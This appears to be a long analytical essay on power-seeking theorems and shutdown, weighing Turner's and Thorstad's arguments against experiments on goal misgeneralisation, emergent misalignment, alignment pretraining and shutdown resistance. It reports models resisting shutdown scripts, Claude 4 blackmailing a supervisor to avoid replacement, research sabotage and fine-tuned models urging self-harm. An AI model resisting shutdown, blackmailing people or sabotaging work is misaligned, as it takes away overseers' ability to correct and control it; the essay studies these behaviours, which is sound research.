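The first experiments on this used small game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded.

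An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the researchers used that rate as a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. This small difference may come from learning to avoid monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. If so, this network could not have valued the coin, even though that goal was compatible with its training data.

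Langosco and colleagues ran three other tests:

| Training | New situation | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top-right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

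These results don't look like a random relabelling. The behaviour was the same across several training runs with different random seeds, whereas goals drawn independently and uniformly from the compatible ones would have differed between runs. The agents' apparent goals were also simple, such as "go right" or "find yellow".

A uniform draw also can't explain how the results change when the training data is more varied. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on new levels. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. If training left the values of unseen states free to be shuffled, we couldn't use a few coins in new places to predict what the agent would do when coins were elsewhere. The networks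 instead extended what they had learned from a small number of examples to a class of situations.

The experiments also make it harder to say what an agent's goal is. The training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high scores to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the positions its critic scored highest. The theorem's first assumption requires us to say whether the actor or the critic defines the agent's goal.

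Turner used similar mazes to argue against the theorem in an online discussion with Krakovna. During training, the cheese had always been in the top-right five-by-five squares. Almost none of the reward functions that fit such training would send the agent to that region of a new maze, so drawing one of them uniformly at random would almost never produce the observed behaviour. Turner had predicted beforehand that the agent would head for the top right and look for cheese more strongly once there, because he assumed that agents become attached to obvious correlates of past reward.

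Krakovna agreed that compatible goals don't predict how a network generalises. She claimed only that they can predict power-seeking. She expected agents with the motivations Turner described to seek power too, because power-seeking goes along with many kinds of reward. Turner said he still expected instrumental convergence from agents that plan, but that this theorem gave no valid argument for it.

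Krakovna's reply is plausible, but it replaces the counting argument with a different one. It predicts power-seeking because useful resources accompany reward in training, so a network may come to value them for their own sake. The agent that went after more keys than it could use is a small example, since keys were only a means of opening chests. Such a bias would favour B even without symmetry. But the same mechanism could make an agent value stopping when told to, if its training had consistently rewarded that.

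### From insecure code to bad advice

Krakovna also said that she hadn't meant the theorem to cover language models, though some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. The best-known evidence on how fine-tuned models behave in situations their training data didn't cover comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models on answers containing insecure code, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the answers from OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-4o, which told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

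According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce misalignment, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough, and the effect depended on what writing such code in that context implied about the writer.

The misalignment was also far from universal. Betley and colleagues reported that 4.7% of coherent answers from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the recipe and got 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3% to 10.1% on 400 answers.

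After fine-tuning on bad code, the model's other answers went wrong in a recognisable direction. If the training had shuffled its other values at random, we'd expect assorted oddities. Researchers disagree about why this happened. Domingues and colleagues list three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character that the model could already play, the model learns the intent implied by the data, or the effect comes from the training process itself. They consider the question open because each explanation rests on different data and models.

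Some evidence suggests that the direction exists before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. A relabelling that treated all unseen questions alike wouldn't be predictable from earlier activity.

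But the features that networks follow can be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) started from the apparently reassuring result that a handful of good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once, and traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. So it is only roughly right that networks generalise along human concepts, since they can also follow features such as answer length, which nobody would have chosen to teach.

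This structure seems to favour B over A when models are trained on insecure code, since Domingues and colleagues report an earlier finding that such models tend to seek control and violate privacy. Models trained on incorrect advice tend instead to give directly harmful recommendations, which has little to do with power. Domingues and colleagues' own benchmark covers eight models and thirteen datasets, twelve of which have a control with the same prompts and good answers. The controls showed almost no effect, but models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so we can learn little about power-seeking from a single misalignment rate.

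### One per cent of the pretraining text

Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already read a great deal about AI, including many stories in which it turns on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reading matters by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model read ordinary web text. Another read web text with most discussion of AI removed, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the documents. The other two read ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

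The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action was usually attractive as a means to other ends, such as preserving the system, gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, so it is fairly close to B. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles but none of the 1,503 drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
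|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content would score 50%, because there are two actions and the researchers tried both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was therefore only a little better than chance, and that isn't evidence of a settled preference for power. The textbook column is more informative, because each article question had thousands of closely matching documents. On the new textbook questions, extra stories about good AI systems still had an effect, but extra stories about bad ones made no difference.

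On the textbook questions, the odds of a misaligned choice fell from 40:60 to 6:94, a weight ratio of about ten, or 3.4 bits. This is small beside the 605 bits in Turner's pixel example, but the 605 bits are for a bias that favours A over each member of B separately. These scenarios offer a choice between two *kinds* of action, and the model moved towards the aligned kind even in situations the documents had not covered, so a few bits can be enough to reverse a forecast that starts near even odds.

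The differences between the models changed but persisted after later training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. But the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

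When the researchers added the good stories only in the last 1% of pretraining, the final misalignment rate was 15.2%, slightly higher than the 13.2% they got by spreading about ten times as much synthetic text throughout. But the good stories did not protect against emergent misalignment from narrow fine-tuning.

These models are small by current standards, each condition had one training run, and the models answered multiple-choice questions instead of taking actions. Answering a question about shutdown is very different from facing shutdown, and a later section covers experiments in which language models did face it. Still, language models acquire most of their expectations about unfamiliar situations during pretraining, and here changing 1% of the text shifted those expectations in a chosen direction. Treating training as a uniform draw leaves out this effect.

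### Copying people, then rewarding results

Pretraining is a form of imitation, in which the model learns to predict what people wrote. Turner exempts imitation learning from his results because it doesn't assign outcomes values that could be swapped. An agent that copies recorded games would behave the same way under all six utility functions in the Pac-Man table, so in the theorem's terms, the procedure is stubborn with respect to θ.

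Changing the agent's data would redirect it. If we replaced the recordings with games in which players go for the apple, the agent would too. Betley's insecure code and the synthetic stories of Tice and colleagues both redirected models in this way. We could therefore let θ be the dataset and ask the retargetability question again, but a permutation-invariant distribution over datasets is even less plausible than one over goals. People's recorded behaviour is heavily weighted towards the ordinary, which is the bias Turner was counting on. But it doesn't entirely favour A, because people generally try to stay alive and keep their options open, and a faithful copy would do some of that too.

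Reinforcement learning after imitation puts values on outcomes again. Developers of language models commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the imitator, and the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form. If the imitator ends in outcome *x* with probability π₀(*x*), and β is the strength of the penalty, the new probability is

$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{\theta(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose Pac-Man has copied players who run into the ghost 90% of the time and reach each fruit 5% of the time. We then train him on each of the six reward functions from the first table, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0. With a strong penalty (β = 5), he still dies more often than not under all six. His best chance of survival is about 36%, when death has a reward of 0. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it takes less reward to override the same habit. He then probably dies in the two cases where death has the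 top reward and probably survives in the other four, which is the original count.

That example assumes training finds the best policy, but real training can reinforce only what the model tries. Turner thought that reinforcement-learning agents of a few years ago were harmless partly because they never stumbled on long plans for keeping themselves running. Imitation increases the risk here, because a model that has learned from human text can already produce such plans, and reward can reinforce them from the start.

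Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning of this kind, so their experiment can't show how much reward it would take to override a model's pretraining. In the formula, that amount depends on the strength of the penalty and on which outcomes earn more reward, and developers choose both.

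## Does designers' intent answer the argument?

Developers choose rewards, data and penalties because they want a particular kind of system. In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad objects that the theorems don't account for this, which he calls designer neutrality. He says we want to know what will probably happen given the choices designers make, not what might happen if they used no judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but says defenders have to argue that it is. Without that argument, he thinks we learn at most that designers should use some judgement.

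A critic in an online discussion of the theorems gave an example. An agent can quit a game at any step or carry on, up to a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards quitting at one particular step. When the agent reaches step 436, one reward function favours quitting and 999,564 favour carrying on. But a developer who wants an agent that quits at step 436 can put the reward there, however many reward functions favour carrying on. The developer's choice supplies the roughly 20 bits needed to pick one step out of a million.

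This works because the developer knows exactly what each reward function leads to. Turner considered a similar case, in which an agent sees a green pixel if and only if it has sought power, and we know that its utility function gives zero to any history containing a green pixel. He agreed that this knowledge could overturn the default expectation of power-seeking, but thought relying on such knowledge would be risky, because much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing what an objective will lead to. So Turner and Thorstad agree that knowing enough about the designers' choices can override the count, but disagree about how much control those choices provide.

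Thorstad finds designer neutrality most clearly in an older model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. The model's universe has several regions, each containing bits that are unspent, spent or disordered. The agent gains a unit of energy by disordering an unspent bit, and can use a unit to restore a spent one. It wants as many unspent bits as possible but gives some regions more weight than others, so it disorders bits in low-weight regions to restore bits in high-weight ones. If humans live in a low-weight region, they lose their resources. Thorstad replies that the designers presumably set the weights and would give a large weight to the region where humans live. The agent would then bring resources in from elsewhere.

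That is right about where the resources go, but a large weight isn't enough to make the agent safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had pointed out that such an agent would still interfere with the human region, restoring many of its bits and burning the rest. This benefits people only if unspent bits represent what people want, so designers have to get the content of the goal right as well as its weight.

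In his 2026 paper, Thorstad notes that a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is technically misaligned, but a catastrophe requires much larger errors. The agent has to either care far too little about disempowering people (what he calls catastrophic underweighting) or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm (rapid swamping). He accepts that training goes wrong to some degree, but sees no good argument that it goes this wrong. Whether designers' intent answers the argument therefore depends on how large training errors are compared with the lead that designers try to give the intended option.

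For shutdown, designers can't simply make that lead as large as possible. An agent that strongly prefers to be off is useless, because it will try to get switched off instead of working. If the agent ranks every pair of outcomes, even a slight preference for staying on may lead it to resist shutdown, and a slight preference for being off may lead it to seek shutdown. Only an exact tie reliably avoids both, and training will rarely produce one. (One proposal is to train agents with incomplete preferences, so that they don't rank shorter and longer periods of operation against each other.) Designers have no such reason to keep the lead small when the alternative is disempowering humanity. Their intent is therefore a better answer to the fear of catastrophe than to the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown.

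### Rewards that people actually write

Designers also can't, or wouldn't, write most of the reward functions in an orbit. A reader of Turner's results objected that people tend to specify "natural" utility functions, which are generally continuous and depend on only a few parameters. For example, a reward for a robot's speed increases smoothly with speed. If we swap the rewards for two arbitrary speeds, we get a function nobody would write, with a high reward at 2 metres per second, a low one at 2.01 and a high one again at 2.02.

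Turner replied that he had meant his list of limitations to cover this. He later called it unrealistic to assume that the set of plausible utility functions contains every relabelled version of its members. Developers reward features they can observe, such as touchdowns scored or dots eaten, and most relabelled versions of such a reward follow no simple rule. Choosing a separate reward for each state is practically impossible in a world with a trillion states.

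But the retargetability theorem requires only the swaps that lead from A to B, and we can often make those swaps between features instead of states. Suppose an agent can go left, where it can end up on either of two squares, or right, where it can end up on any of three. If each square has its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favour going right. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square, and the agent can reach only a triangle on the left but either a circle or a star on the right. At least two thirds of the ways to rearrange the three shapes' rewards favour going right, so restricting the rewards to simple ones has strengthened the guarantee.

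A different restriction can weaken the argument. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive, there are just two reward values to swap, so half the orbit favors living and half favors dying, even if there are a thousand ways to be alive and only one to be dead.

Sometimes the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two map coordinates, and that going left ends at (−1, −1) while going right ends at (1, 1). Swapping the two weights doesn't affect which end is better, because the two coordinates are equal at each end. Every version in the orbit favours going right if the weights have a positive sum, and left if the sum is negative. To predict what the agent will do, we have to know whether the designers chose weights with a positive or negative sum.

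Turner's StarCraft II example also depends on the signs of the reward's weights. He imagines training an agent to play this strategy game with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If all the weights are zero, training does nothing and the agent soon loses. If they are all negative, it learns to throw its resources away. If any weight is positive, he expects it to gather as much of that resource as it can, and so to stay alive. A developer who wants the agent to collect anything therefore gets one that seeks power within the game. This prediction relies on the developer's intent and needs no relabelling. People mostly build agents to get things done, so designers' intent can favour B as well as A.

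Turner thinks our ways of specifying objectives are expressive enough to allow the necessary swaps in the appropriate situations. That's plausible for swaps between tasks, since a company that could reward an agent for booking flights could also reward it for booking hotels. It's much less plausible that a developer who rewards an agent for accepting shutdown could just as easily have chosen to reward it for resisting. That reward function would have to come about by mistake, so defenders of the retargetability argument need an argument about such mistakes.

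### More ways to get it wrong

Turner has come to think that instrumental convergence owes more to how easily we can redirect the agents we design. He also thinks that the more ways there are to get a design wrong, the more likely it is, before we look at other evidence, that we got it wrong. His reasoning allows for designers who try hard to write a good objective rather than choosing at random, because the relabelled goals can represent the ways they could fail.

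The theorems support this. They cover every orbit, so designers can't protect themselves from mix-ups by choosing an especially benign family of goals. They also cover satisficers, so asking an agent to try less hard doesn't help. And the number of ways to fail can be astronomical, as in the pixel example with its ratio of 10¹⁸². Turner concludes that we must either really know what we're doing or find methods that are somehow hard to get wrong. This is a fairly strong reply to Thorstad, because good intentions aren't enough if a small slip changes the outcome completely.

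Still, having more ways to fail doesn't always make failure more likely. A ten-digit phone number has almost ten billion wrong versions, but someone with a one in a thousand chance of mistyping each digit will get it wrong about 1.0% of the time. Adding an eleventh digit multiplies the number of wrong versions by ten but raises the chance of a mistake only to 1.1%, because it adds just one more digit to get right.

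The following calculation is an illustration of when the number of alternatives does matter, not a model of any real system. Suppose the option that designers intend is worth 5 units more than each alternative. Training gets the value of the intended option right, but adds an error to the value of every alternative. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent picks whichever option then has the highest value. A given alternative overtakes the intended option only if its error is greater than 5. The probability of this is

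$$p=1-\Phi(5)\approx 2.9\times10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If there are *N* alternatives and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one overtakes the intended option is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

This reaches one half when *N* is about ln 2 / *p*, or 2.4 million. But if a single error affects all the alternatives equally, either all of them overtake the intended option or none do, so their number makes no difference.

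| Number of alternatives | Chance of failure, independent errors | Chance of failure, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 0.00003% |
| 2.4 million | 50% | 0.00003% |
| 10 million | 94% | 0.00003% |

Turner's inference from the number of alternatives therefore works when errors are independent, because each extra alternative gives training another chance to make a large mistake. When errors are shared, extra alternatives, like the extra wrong phone numbers, need not make a mistake more likely. In terms of the earlier bound, shared errors allow the weight ratio *k* to grow with *n*.

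Even with independent errors, the size of the count can be misleading. Large errors are rare under a normal distribution, so a lead of about 29 units gives even odds against 10¹⁸² alternatives, less than six times the 5-unit lead needed against 2.4 million. But the result is very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. If the errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, 1,600 alternatives are enough for an even chance that one overtakes a 5-unit lead, and even odds against 10¹⁸² require a lead of nearly 300 units. We can't learn the size of the lead or the shape of the tails by counting permutations.

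Real errors are probably partly shared. If half of their variance is shared, 2.4 million alternatives have about a 2.5% chance of producing a failure, compared with 50% if the errors are independent.

A natural reward function that depends on a few features can go wrong in only a few ways, but this doesn't settle the question in the critic's favour, because an agent can combine features. Suppose the alternatives are all the combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, which makes about a million. Training introduces an independent error in the value of each feature, which raises or lowers the value of every outcome with the feature and does the opposite, by the same amount, to every outcome without it. If we scale these errors so that the total for each outcome still has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that some alternative overtakes the intended option is about 1.3%, compared with 26% for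 a million independent errors. But 1.3% is still about 45,000 times the chance for a single alternative, because the agent can choose the combination whose value all 20 errors raise.

### The decent person with many bad options

Shared errors also help explain why Thorstad's example of the old lady is convincing. A decent person's concern for her rules out every crime on the list, and the same concern would rule out a hundred others if we added them. The person doesn't evaluate each crime separately, with a new chance of error each time.

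Thorstad argues that when an AI system recognises which of its options would disempower humanity, the number of such options matters only if we have already assumed serious defects in the system's moral understanding or motivation. He thinks we can't take a lack of understanding for granted, citing evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. He allows that a system might understand that something is wrong and not care, but says this also needs an argument.

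This is a reasonable demand, but the comparison works because a decent person has already learned a general concern for others. Someone who lacks that concern might consider any crime on the list. Shared errors in the calculation above work the same way, because one error affects every alternative at once. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, the intended option loses 16% of the time, whether there is one alternative or a billion. For example, if the people rating an agent's work consistently reward it for finishing tasks and never notice how it deals with attempts to interrupt it, they might teach it to overvalue every way of staying in operation. A critic who points out that errors are shared has shown that the large number of alternatives doesn't matter, but still has to show that the shared error is small.

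One of Thorstad's proposed fixes has the same problem. He suggests that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe could estimate the probability that humans would judge an action non-catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by that probability or its square. It could also ignore any action that falls below some threshold. If the agent has a good general idea of what humans consider catastrophic, this removes a whole category of actions, however many there are. But if its estimates contain independent errors, an agent that searches through millions of actions will tend to find the catastrophic ones it has misjudged most badly. Thorstad accepts that his opponents would have replies, but thinks these would go far beyond what the theorem covers.

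### Counting sheep

Whether errors are independent depends partly on which outcomes an agent treats as alike. Thorstad's Dreamland, a network of sheep-counting states that an agent can never leave, illustrates this.

In a simplified version, suppose an agent can shut down, stay in a library or stay in a garden, and its values for the three options are independent draws from the same distribution. Shutdown then has a one in three chance of being the best option. If we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 98 states, any of which the agent can stay in, the chance that the best option is in Dreamland is 98%. But if the agent values all the Dreamland states alike, they count as a single draw, and the chance returns to one in three.

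Valuing similar states alike breaks permutation symmetry. Suppose an agent values the library at 3, the garden at 2 and every sheep-counting state at 1. Those values have 9,900 distinct arrangements over the 100 states, and a permutation-invariant distribution makes them all equally likely. The sheep-counting states all have the same value in only two of those arrangements. An agent that values sheep-counting states alike could have only those two, so a distribution over such agents gives the other 9,898 probability zero.

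Defenders of the theorems can say that agents would value all the sheep-counting states equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks it abandons the style of argument that led to the original conclusion. If defenders instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, Thorstad replies that the threat wouldn't last, because developers could build a Dreamland and teach agents about it.

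Even if agents would enter Dreamland, the problem may not be as easy to fix as Thorstad suggests. He stipulates that Dreamland is harmless, but a real machine needs electricity to count sheep, and an agent that cares about counting them has a reason to stop people from cutting off the supply. Developers would also have little use for agents that abandon their work for Dreamland, so they would probably train them not to want it.

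The better reply is to agree that similar states should count as one, and then count the kinds of outcome that agents treat as different. Turner's example with the shapes already does this. It counts all the sheep-counting states as one outcome but keeps the cherry and the apple separate, because an agent could easily have a goal that distinguishes between them. An agent can still bring about many kinds of outcome if it stays on, but only one if it shuts down. The theorem then applies to these kinds, with *n* as the number of relabelled copies of shutdown among them.

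This answers the objection that sheep-counting states inflate the count, but it makes *n* depend on how the agent groups outcomes. If the agent cares mainly about which fruit it gets, the groups are fruits, and survival leads to most of them. If it cares mainly about whether humans remain in control, every way of disempowering them belongs to one group, like the sheep-counting states, so the number of ways to take over the world is irrelevant. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad says that once we discuss how agents evaluate states, we lose access to most of the results. That's slightly too strong, since the theorem still applies to any groups whose values we can freely swap, but we first have to find out what those groups are.

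Another critic of Turner's showed that changing how states are described can also make the tendency towards power disappear. If each state's description includes a record of all past actions, the agent can do the same things as before, but no two histories lead to the same state. When each of these states gets an independently drawn reward, every state has the same amount of power by the definition Turner and colleagues use. This is a natural way to describe a chatbot's states, since its state may be all the text so far. Turner agreed that, as far as he could tell, no goals are robustly instrumental in that setting. He thought the theory was right to reflect this, because the description of the states determines which reward functions we can express. But switching to the longer description doesn't change the chatbot, and whether it resists shutdown depends on which differences between those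 states affect its choices after training.

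## Which way do the biases of present systems point?

Developers deliberately bias the training of present systems. They want systems that stop when told to, which favours A. But their customers pay for agents that finish long jobs, and an agent can't finish a job if it stops halfway, loses access to its files or runs out of computing budget. Turner grants that we may not want to escape power-seeking incentives entirely, because we probably want smart agents to seek power for us. He also thinks most outcomes that need power would, in practice, involve the agent first gaining power over people.

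### What it costs to make an agent neutral

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example of what developers lose by removing the incentive to keep going. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer periods of operation. The agents walk around a small grid collecting coins, and pressing a button on the grid makes the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues want an agent to spread its choices evenly over the possible game lengths, which they measure by

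$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)$$

where π is the agent's policy and *L* is the length of the game. With two possible lengths, the score is highest, at 1, when the agent picks each length half the time. A second score, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length.

Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, but it still scores perfectly on usefulness because it did as well as possible in each game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thorstad concludes that we should find out how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting this loss. That's reasonable, but if longer operation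 is so valuable, developers who don't use the method will be training their agents to prolong their own operation.

An agent can want to carry on and still stop when asked. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it on command. An AI agent might also stop because it takes a shutdown request as evidence that something is going badly wrong, or because it cares about doing what people ask. Developers train for this by rewarding models for following instructions and refusing harmful requests. If the training works, the agent places a low value on anything that involves carrying on after being told to stop.

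### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

The best-known test of whether it works comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, who first reported their results in 2025. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they asked thirteen language models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message saying that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

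These models had a task to complete and no instruction to allow shutdown. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over every other instruction.

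Thorstad sees little evidence here of a catastrophic danger. This was one study of one harmless task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained when models were instructed to allow shutdown. That is a fair reading of the runs with that instruction. Without it, however, the three models that resisted most were also the most capable, which is more worrying than if resistance were unrelated to capability.

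In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the experiment at Google DeepMind to find out why models resisted. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance word about shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
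| Shutdown takes precedence over the problems, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Solve the problems (shutdown comes only after the answers are in) | 100% |

In the first three conditions, a model counted as non-compliant if it did anything except immediately use the command, even if it was only trying to submit its answers early. So the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. Each of the last three rows had no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, at least for those exact prompts.

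The same clarified prompts removed the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. BlueDot's one-week project *Shutdown resistance revisited* repeated part of this with Palisade's code. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs when instructed to allow shutdown (Palisade had reported 23.4%), and it never resisted with DeepMind-style prompts. But Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions did not remove the resistance completely. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's wording worked less well in their setup too, and they don't claim that their own wording would work everywhere.

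They also read Gemini's written reasoning. It included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs in the first condition, and in 89% of the smaller number of non-compliant runs in the second. If Gemini was treating the situation as a puzzle to solve, it may not have been trying to survive.

The last row of the table seems the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should still resist shutdown after handing in its answers, and none of the three did. A model that stays on only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done. A member of the Palisade team has since agreed with Nanda that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

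But staying on to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. A commenter made this point in reply to Rajamanoharan and Nanda, arguing that a system doesn't need a lasting desire to survive, because it can work out in each session that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task. The commenter expected this reasoning to become stronger because developers select systems for high performance on long tasks.

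One author replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also include a constraint that takes priority, which should be harder with a goal built in by training. The results partly support this. Telling o3 to allow shutdown reduced its resistance from about nine runs in ten to one in fifty, a shift of about nine bits in favour of A. If we treat the prompt as the parameter θ, these models are easy to redirect, and a single sentence can move them towards A. We learn little from counting the possible prompts that would lead to resistance, because developers choose the instructions that begin every session.

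The commenter's better objection is that the sentence has to address shutdown specifically. Developers can't list every unwanted thing that might help with a task, and the commenter doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would be enough. The author agreed that it wouldn't be enough in this environment, because the user's intent is unclear to the model. So the fix removes only one way of reaching B, whereas a general disposition to defer to people would cover them all.

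### Blackmail without a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) produced a result that is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In its best-known scenario, Claude 4 could infer from fictional company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to an extract quoted in the same online discussion, most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have exactly the same priorities.

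Anthropic wasn't sure why, but suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup. Some models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others distrusted the description of the replacement, and some immediately cited the importance of self-preservation.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, traces most of the behaviour in Claude 4 to its training data. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic story, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in such stories.

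Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Counting goals can't explain this, since changing the name doesn't change how many goals favour sabotage. The difference would make sense if safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

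| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The model in the last row learned to give people thoughtful advice and then behaved better when it faced temptations itself, though it had never practised this in training. If training had dealt with each situation separately, such a small and different dataset should have had almost no effect. Developers can therefore add biases that act on a broad category of behaviour, and biases of this kind don't weaken as the number of ways to misbehave grows.

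The same experiment also shows how easily developers could get this wrong. The advice dataset went through several rounds of drafting, and the last round rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. A team that skipped it could have believed it was training for good behaviour while achieving almost nothing. This gives some support to Turner's worry that there are many ways to mess up.

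In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. That divides the odds of blackmail by about eight, similar to the effect Tice and colleagues got from changing 1% of the pretraining text. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, and even the model that hadn't been trained on these texts became better aligned as the reinforcement learning went on. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards in training hadn't caused the problem. But the reinforcement learning in this experiment aimed at harmlessness, so the result is much weaker evidence about rewards for coding or for completing long tasks. Kutasov and colleagues also say they wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating.

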